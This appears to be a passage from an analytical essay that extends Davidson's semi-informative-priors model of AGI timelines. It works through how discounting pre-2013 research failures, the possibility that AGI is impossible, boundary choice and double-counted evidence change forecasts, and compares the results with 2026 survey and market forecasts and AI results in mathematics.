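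| Virtual successes | 2030, old era in full | 2030, old era ignored | 2050, old era in full | 2050, old era ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 19.3% |

The discount can multiply the forecast for 2030 by 1.85 when v = 0.5, by 1.48 when v = 1, and by 1.26 when v = 2.

Davidson points out that someone who chooses a lower v may also want a higher first-trial probability. A forecaster who initially gave AGI about an even chance of arriving within a century could express that belief as N = 100 with v = 1, which gives 50%, or roughly as N = 50 with v = 0.5, which gives 56%. If the forecaster counts every year in full, the two versions also give similar probabilities for 2050, 12.4% and 10.7%. If the forecaster ignores the old era, they give 17.5% and 21.6%, so the discount doubles the second version's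 forecast. Davidson could treat the choice between these versions as minor, but it matters more to a forecaster who discounts heavily.

### When AGI might be impossible

Old failures can also affect the forecast by making it more probable that AGI is impossible. In the basic model, AGI always arrives eventually if people keep trying. Davidson relaxes this by giving some initial probability to the hypothesis that AGI can never be built. Under that hypothesis, failure is certain every year, so its probability rises with each year that passes without AGI.

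In his example, the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on the usual model. With N = 100, the model gave the 64 failures up to 2020 a probability of 99/163, or 61%. The probability that AGI is impossible therefore rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) = 29%

and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 6.3%.

The higher the first-trial probability, the less likely the past failures were if AGI is possible, so the more they raise the probability that it is impossible. In Davidson's results, the probability of impossibility by 2020 was 37% for a first-trial probability of 1/50, 52% for 1/20 and 67% for 1/10. The corresponding forecasts for 2036 were 7.9%, 7.7% and 5.9%, so raising the first-trial probability above 1/50 lowered the forecast. Davidson finds the shift towards impossibility implausibly large at these high values and takes it as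 a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. By the same calculation, Laplace's rule would have given a 94% probability by the end of 2020 that AGI was impossible.

A discount should apply to this inference too. If the hand-written programs of the 1970s were a poor test of how hard AGI is, they were also a poor test of whether it is possible. The new calculations below keep the 20% starting probability and extend the record to the end of 2026.

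| First-trial probability | Weight on old era | AGI impossible | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 95% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 88% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 79% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| 1/100 | 1 | 30% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| 1/100 | 0.25 | 24% | 2.3% | 12.0% |
| 1/100 | 0 | 22% | 2.7% | 13.6% |

With Laplace's prior, ignoring the old era now multiplies the forecast for 2030 by almost 16, compared with 3.9 in the basic model. The additional increase comes from the fall in the probability that AGI is impossible, from 95% to 79%, which makes AGI about 3.9 times as likely to be possible. With N = 100, the multiplier is 1.64, only slightly above the basic model's 1.48.

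Doubt about N has much the same effect. Davidson considers a forecaster who gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020 the failures had cut the weight on 1/10 to 7% and raised the weight on 1/1,000 to 56%. Extending the calculation to the end of 2026 gives a 1.4% chance of AGI by 2030 and 7.3% by 2050. If the forecaster ignores the old era, the weight on 1/10 is still 17%, and the chances rise to 4.1% and 16.7%.

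The discount roughly triples the forecast for 2030, even though it has little effect on two of the three priors. The old failures had reduced the weight on the optimistic prior almost to zero, and without them it keeps more weight. If the forecaster leaves out that prior, 1/10, the discount raises the forecast for 2050 only from 6.1% to 9.5%. The ratio rule therefore understates the effect of a discount for anyone who is unsure of N and takes high first-trial probabilities seriously.

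### What forecasters expected in 2026

Many forecasters in 2026 gave AGI a much higher probability than the table shows for any N of 50 or more. Their definitions of AGI differed from Davidson's, so the comparison is rough.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May of that year. The institute asked panellists for the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. This definition requires better performance than Davidson's but allows a higher cost.

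The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

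Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected AGI much sooner. In the second half of 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, which implies a slightly more than 50% chance by the end of that year. They gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036.

Their question concerns a single software system that can pass several tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, lists one of them as a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio in which judges try to identify the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and also too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have new scientific insights.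 The people who answer are also unusually interested in AI, which may bias the result.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, gave a similar date in 2026, when he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He attached no probability to the date, and he leads a company that is trying to build AGI.

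These expectations are fairly new. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and 20.5% by 2050. Five AI specialists gave 9% and 46%. The superforecasters' probabilities were below those in the table's N = 100 row for 2030 and above them for 2050, whatever the weight on the old era. They were judging the AI systems of the time, which the model leaves out, and those systems made AGI look unlikely only in the near term.

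The wording of a question can also change the answer by more than any discount does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave the same chance to the full automation of all occupations only by 2116, although a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second. Hadshar describes a similar inconsistency among superforecasters, who in a survey after the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, lower than the 20.5% they had given for Bostrom's verdict by 2050.

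### Why a discount cannot close the gap

At a0 = 0, the forecast depends only on the initial prior and the 14 failures since 2013. With one virtual success, those failures keep the probability of AGI below about 22% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, however optimistic the initial prior. With these assumptions, the forecast cannot match the Metaculus figure of just over 50% by 2030.

The forecast can reach the experts' 40% by 2050, but only with an unusual combination of inputs. This takes a first-trial probability of 1/23 if the old era is discounted completely, or 1/9 if it has a weight of 0.25. If the old era counts in full, the forecast for 2050 cannot exceed 25.5%, whatever the first-trial probability.

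A forecaster could also count each recent year as more than one trial, because research effort and computing power have grown so fast. The highest forecast in Davidson's summary does this based on computing power, with a high first-trial probability and a start date of 2000. It gives a 28% probability of AGI by 2036, compared with 75% on Metaculus for almost the same date.

The forecasts also differ in how the annual chance of AGI changes over time. In Davidson's model with calendar years, it falls after every year without AGI. The experts' answers imply that it rises, from roughly 1.6% until 2039 to 2.6% in the decade after that. No choice of N, v or a0 can produce this rise. The experts presumably expect AI systems to get closer to AGI over time, and a count of past failures doesn't measure how close they are.

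In the basic model, each year without AGI pushes the median date back by two years, one because time has passed and one because the forecaster has become more pessimistic. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. This is close to the model's prediction, but Wiblin attributes the delay to research results. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check the answer, but the improvement did not carry over to messier work such as organising an event. In addition, more than two thirds of the gain came from giving models longer to think, which is expensive to repeat.

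By the second half of 2026, the median had moved three years earlier again. A forecaster who counts only failures could not have made that change, because AGI had not arrived in the meantime.

The evidence of progress had changed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved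 hundreds of other important open problems.

The experts' forecasts from the spring may already be out of date for the same reason. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The basic model can be used to calculate how strong such evidence must be to justify the higher forecasts. In this model, the odds of AGI within m years are m to the total number of failures. With N = 100, the odds for 2030 are 4 to 169 if the old era counts in full and 4 to 113 if the forecaster discounts it completely. To reach the even odds on Metaculus, today's AI systems would have to be 42 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it does not, or 28 times with the complete discount. To reach the experts'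 40% by 2050, the figures are 4.7 and 3.1. In both cases, the complete discount reduces the required strength of evidence by a third.

A factor of 28 is large but not absurd. If AGI does not arrive by 2030, the model's median date is more than a century later, and few people would have expected a world that far from AGI to contain AI systems like those of 2026. But success at mathematics may be a poor sign of general ability, since mathematics is one of the easily checked subjects that misled forecasters in 2025. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, as he and most other forecasters expected.

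Suppose one forecaster judges the evidence from current systems to be thirty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, and another judges it to be only three times as likely. With N = 100, the first gives AGI a 42% chance by 2030 with the old era at full weight and 52% without it. The second gives 7% and 10%. Their disagreement about current systems separates their forecasts by at least 35 percentage points at any given discount, while going from no discount to a full one raises the first forecast by ten points and the second by three.

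## Checking a discounted forecast for errors

A forecaster who discounts the old years can err by giving them too little weight or by counting the same evidence twice. Since long before deep learning, researchers have disagreed about how much the early failures should count.

### Whether the early researchers could have succeeded

In the 1990s, many experienced AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had achieved so little. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) replied that a lack of computing power had stalled the field for thirty of those years. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. But a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in 1990, as it had in 1960, because AI budgets were small and more research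 groups had to share them.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain from that needed to match the retina, which detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. If he was right, researchers had about a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed for most of the old era, and we can learn almost nothing from their failures about what they could have done with enough of it.

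He used computer chess as a rough comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until one beat the world champion in 1997, while most of AI stalled. But chess rewards raw speed more than most tasks do, so this supports his view only modestly. Sutton (2019) made a broader version of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on seventy years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that use growing computing power eventually win by a large margin, and that most researchers had worked as if their computing power would stay constant.

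The opposing view is that researchers lacked ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, researchers in those years were making real attempts. Capable people spent decades looking for the missing ideas without finding them, which suggests that they are hard to find.

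Later events don't fully support either side. Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* that computers reached the power Moravec had projected for 2010 in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. One explanation is that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated that training might take around 10³³ operations. If so, even Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations were only about a two-millionth of what was needed, and the years since 2012 were poor tests too. A forecaster who accepts this argument should discount the evidence from both eras. With N = 100 and no failures counted, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 19.5%.

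Cotra also considered the possibility that training AGI takes only as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood. Several companies could already have afforded such a training run, and she counted their failure to produce a transformative system as strong evidence against this possibility. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* objects that nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been invented. The objection is sound, but if affordable hardware was already sufficient, the continuing failure is evidence that the algorithm is hard to find.

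Both shortages were probably real, which supports a weight between 0 and 1. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible can instead average the forecasts with and without the old years, which gives 15.0% for 2050 with N = 100.

### Failed attempts and failed predictions

People who doubt that AGI is near often point to a history of overconfident predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Moravec thought in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he expected affordable machines with the necessary power in about 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the power needed also grew, from one trillion operations a second to a hundred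 trillion.

A missed prediction is a different kind of evidence from a year of research that didn't produce AGI. The count of failures already includes the twenty years after 1965, so a forecaster who lowers p, the annual chance of AGI, for those years and then lowers it again because Simon was wrong has used the same fact twice. Moravec's early dates depended on funding that never came, so missing them doesn't show that the funded project would have failed.

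Missed predictions are better evidence about the people who make them, especially about their claims that a new method has made the past irrelevant, so they should affect the choice of discount. A forecaster who thinks such claims are usually wrong might give only a one in three chance that the old years are irrelevant. With N = 100, weighting the forecasts from a full discount and no discount by those odds gives a 14.1% chance of AGI by 2050, about the same as giving the old years a weight of 0.6. Someone who is 80% sure that the old years are irrelevant gets 16.5%.

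### Evidence counted twice

The easiest mistake is to use the success of deep learning twice, first as the reason for discounting old evidence and then as evidence that AGI is near. For example, a forecaster might stop counting the years before 2013 because modern systems can write software and prove theorems, and then raise the probability that AGI will arrive soon for the same reason.

The forecaster in the earlier example judges these abilities to be thirty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as they are if it doesn't. If the forecaster also drops the old years because of these abilities, the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 42% to 52% with N = 100, and from 63% to 89% with Laplace's prior.

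A forecaster can find this error by asking whether the discount would be the same if research effort and computing power had grown as they did but the resulting systems had been disappointing. If not, the discount already contains evidence about results. The forecaster can correct this by choosing the weight from inputs, such as the growth of training compute, and afterwards taking account of what the systems can do, only once. In the example, a weight of 0.25 chosen this way gives a forecast of 49%.

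Hindsight can also lower the initial prior, and Davidson has conceded that hindsight may have made his preferred range too pessimistic. A forecaster who would have chosen 1/44 in 1956 might settle on 1/100 today because AGI had not arrived by 2012. The 1/100 already includes all 56 old failures, since each one adds one to N. Adding them again gives a 12.4% chance of AGI by 2050, instead of the correct 17.5% for someone who started at 1/44.

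Ignoring the old era in this example would give the right answer for the wrong reason. A forecaster who suspects that hindsight has influenced the prior should therefore correct the prior before considering a discount. The forecaster could use cases outside AI, such as the rate of about 1/170 a year for mathematical conjectures, or ask what well-informed people believed in 1956. The optimism before Dartmouth is some reason to choose a higher prior, though Davidson would not go as high as 50%.

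### Moving the boundary and restarting the clock

A forecaster who knows how events turned out can put the boundary just before the most impressive results. The effect of this choice depends on the prior. If the forecaster ignores everything before the boundary and uses Laplace's prior, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 47% with a boundary at the end of 2000, 62% at the end of 2012 and 83% at the end of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. With N = 100, the chance stays between 16.1% and 18.9%.

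It would be a mistake to choose the boundary that fits the record best. Suppose each boundary stands for the claim that AGI was impossible before it. With N = 100, the 70 years without AGI had a 59% probability if success was possible from the start, 88% if it became possible in 2013 and 96% if it became possible in 2023. The claim that AGI will first become possible tomorrow fits perfectly. Later boundaries always win this comparison because they leave fewer years in which AGI could have arrived. (The normalized power prior avoids this particular trap, since the old data alone can't change the weight.)

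A moving boundary can also prevent a forecast from ever being corrected. A forecaster who uses Laplace's prior and always says that the relevant era began ten years ago will give a 58% chance of AGI within fifteen years, whether the forecast is made in 1990, 2020 or 2090, however many failures have accumulated. The best protection is to choose the boundary from a change in inputs or methods that someone could have recognised at the time, and to show the forecast for at least one other date.

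After fixing the boundary, the forecaster needs to recheck the initial prior. Davidson chose his first-trial probabilities for a field that began in 1956. With N = 100, AGI initially had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2055. If the forecaster discards the record up to 2012 but keeps the same prior, then at the start of 2013 AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2111. This later date is strange if the forecaster discarded the record because deep learning had made AGI easier to reach.

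The 1956 prior could be too low or too high for 2013. Researchers in 2013 had fast computers, large collections of data and decades of published methods, which are all reasons for a higher starting chance. They had also learned that vision and language understanding were much harder for machines than the pioneers had supposed, which is a reason for a lower one. A forecaster who discards the old years entirely should therefore choose a new prior. For example, an even chance of AGI within fifty years of the end of 2012 means N = 51, while a one in four chance means N = 151. After the 14 years without AGI since then, these priors give a 27% and a 13% chance of AGI by 2050.

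A milder version of this problem remains if the forecaster keeps the 1956 prior and gives the old years partial weight, because the median of 99 years then means 99 years of work at the recent pace.

### Working backwards from the answer

The formula can produce almost any moderate forecast. Suppose someone has already decided that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. They can get that result with a first-trial probability of 1/27 if they give the old era full weight, 1/55 at half weight, 1/69 at quarter weight, or 1/83 if they ignore it. A reader shown only one of these combinations could easily think the model had produced the 20%.

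A forecaster can reasonably revise the inputs after seeing the result. Davidson says that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to constrain his inputs, to make his beliefs consistent. An absurd result can also reveal a bad input, such as Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth. Revision becomes a problem when the forecaster changes inputs only if the result is unwelcome. Writing down the prior, the boundary and the weight before calculating anything makes such selective changes easier to notice. If the inputs change afterwards, the forecaster can publish both versions and explain the change.

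### A forecast from the end of 1985

The early 1980s, like the years after 2012, looked like a new era. Companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. A forecaster at the end of 1985 who thought this approach had made earlier work irrelevant might have started the new era in 1980. That leaves 23 old failures, from 1957 to 1979, and six new ones. The table gives new calculations of the forecast this person would have made.

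| First-trial probability | AGI by end of | Years before 1980 in full | At quarter weight | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2000 | 33% | 54% | 68% |
| 1/2 | 2026 | 58% | 76% | 85% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 10.5% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 1/100 | 2026 | 24.3% | 27.0% | 28.1% |

Businesses lost interest in expert systems within a few years, and AGI had not arrived by 2000 or by 2026. With Laplace's prior, the discount made a poor forecast much worse. With N = 100, it raised the forecast for 2000 by only two percentage points, and the outcome favours the undiscounted version by 1.02 to 1. The example is therefore a strong reason not to combine a discount with an optimistic prior, but only very weak evidence against discounting itself.

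A forecaster who looked at inputs would have partly avoided the mistake. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to AI programs hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, so no break in computing power around 1980 justified a discount. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s and the number of research groups grew, which might have justified a small discount. In 2012, by contrast, the growth of training compute did speed up.

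Moravec's argument is another test, because he thought conditions had changed in 1990, when the power available to individual AI programs began to double every year. If a forecaster at the end of 1997 had agreed and counted only the seven failures since 1990, the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 would have risen from 17.2% to 21.5% with N = 100, and from 41% to 78% with Laplace's prior. Moravec had good evidence of a change in inputs, and machines soon improved at reading text and recognising speech. But AGI did not follow within 29 years, so a forecaster who is right that conditions have changed can still expect AGI much too soon.

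### A problem that stayed open for 167 years

An example from mathematics points the other way. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released no conventional paper, only code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community verified that the proof is correct, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

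A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have applied Davidson's formula to the 166 years since 1859 without a proof. Starting from the conjecture rate of 1/170, the formula gives a 1 in 336 (0.3%) chance of a proof in 2026 and a median wait of 335 years. Ignoring all 166 years would have raised the chance only to 1 in 170 (0.6%).

The long record of failure was a poor guide once AI could do the work, but discounting it would hardly have helped. The rate of 1/170 came from human mathematicians, and a forecaster who kept it while discarding their failures would have made the same mistake as someone who restarts the AGI clock with a 1956 prior. Forecasters needed to estimate how likely AI was to succeed, and they could not learn that from the years of human effort. They had already moved far from the historical rate. A week before the proof appeared, they expected it in 2035, according to a comment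 by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

Recent failures were misleading too. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result that Claude had found during an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. A Scientific American article that month, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. A proof of the hypothesis came three months later. This matters for AGI forecasters who give every year since 2012 full weight, because the systems of 2013 were far weaker than those of 2026.

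The comparison with AGI has limits, because a computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can't check many of the tasks AGI must do in the same way. A forecaster may also count the proof twice, first as a reason to discount old failures and again as a sign of how capable AI has become.

### Solved problems and fixed lists

The Riemann hypothesis is also a suspiciously convenient example, since people are discussing it because AI solved it. In any collection of long-open problems solved by a new method, the long record of failure will always turn out to have been misleading, because the collection leaves out problems that stayed open after the method changed. Yudkowsky answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That removes much of the suspicion, but the Riemann hypothesis is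 still only one case.

A better test uses a list of problems chosen before the solutions appeared. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems, and human mathematicians solved one of them over the next 25 years. In 2026 AI settled at least two of the remaining six: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI therefore solved more of the list in three months than people had in 25 years, although the list is short.

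The list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős is much longer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began compiling it in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks changes to the database, shows that between September 2025 and October 2026 the number of resolved problems rose by 224 to 576, and the resolved share rose from 35.5% to 47.2%.

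This is not quite the before-and-after comparison a forecaster needs. Fifty-four of the additions were problems that had already been solved when they joined the list. Another 177 changes moved an existing problem to resolved, with six reversals, but the dates record when the database was updated, and the site does not show which solutions came from AI. The tracker also starts in September 2025, so it has no monthly rate from before mathematicians had capable AI tools.

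Some of the solutions were also old. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that answers to Erdős's problems are scattered through the literature, so a problem may be listed as open decades after someone solved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of problem 397, which AI solved in January 2026 but which had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad. In these cases few people had looked during the long time the problem was listed as open, so that time was not a record of repeated failure.

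Other counts have no useful denominator. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of open problems in papers that used AI and classed 510 of them, or 71%, as fully resolved. Researchers rarely write papers about failed attempts, so the 71% is not a success rate. The records also include at least one problem that was not open, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. A separate project screened 700 Erdős problems and reported 13 results, but its success rate was not 13 in 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions already in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

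*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult on his list. Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to submit their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, settled two, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, including a problem that Erdős had posed in 1931.

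At the historical rate of 1/170 per conjecture per year, human mathematicians would settle 0.4 of the 68 in a year, and probably fewer, because Bloom picked problems that had resisted a great deal of effort. AI settled five within months. If we count those months as a full year, the annual chance of settling each problem rose from about 0.6% to 7.4%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.08 on a year of human effort.

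That weight applies to one model working on one kind of problem, and it would be reckless to transfer it to AGI. But the experiment includes the failures that a collection of famous successes leaves out. Decades of human failure were weak evidence about what GPT-6 Astra could do, but it failed on 63 of the 68 conjectures. Even a forecaster who was right to discount the old record heavily would have been wrong to expect the model to solve most of them.

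### What a forecast should report

Many of these errors can't be seen from the final probability alone. They are much easier to find if the forecaster also gives the following details, each illustrated with N = 100 and a weight of 0.25.

- The definition of AGI and the dates of the forecast: Davidson's definition, for the end of 2030 and the end of 2050.
- The initial prior, its source and the waiting time it implies: a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success, from the top of Davidson's range, which makes AGI as likely as not to take more than 99 years of work.
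- The boundary, the reason for it and the result with another date: the end of 2012, when the growth of training compute sped up. Moving it to the end of 2000 changes the 2050 forecast from 15.9% to 15.0%.
- The weight on old years, the evidence for it and its value in effective years: 0.25, from the growth of training compute, which makes 56 old years worth 14 recent ones.
- The forecast at that weight and at both extremes: 3.1% by 2030, with a range from 2.3% to 3.4%, and 15.9% by 2050, with a range from 12.4% to 17.5%.
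- The place where evidence about current AI systems enters: nowhere in these figures, so a reader can still add it once.
- Any inputs that changed after the forecaster saw the result, with the original forecast beside the new one.
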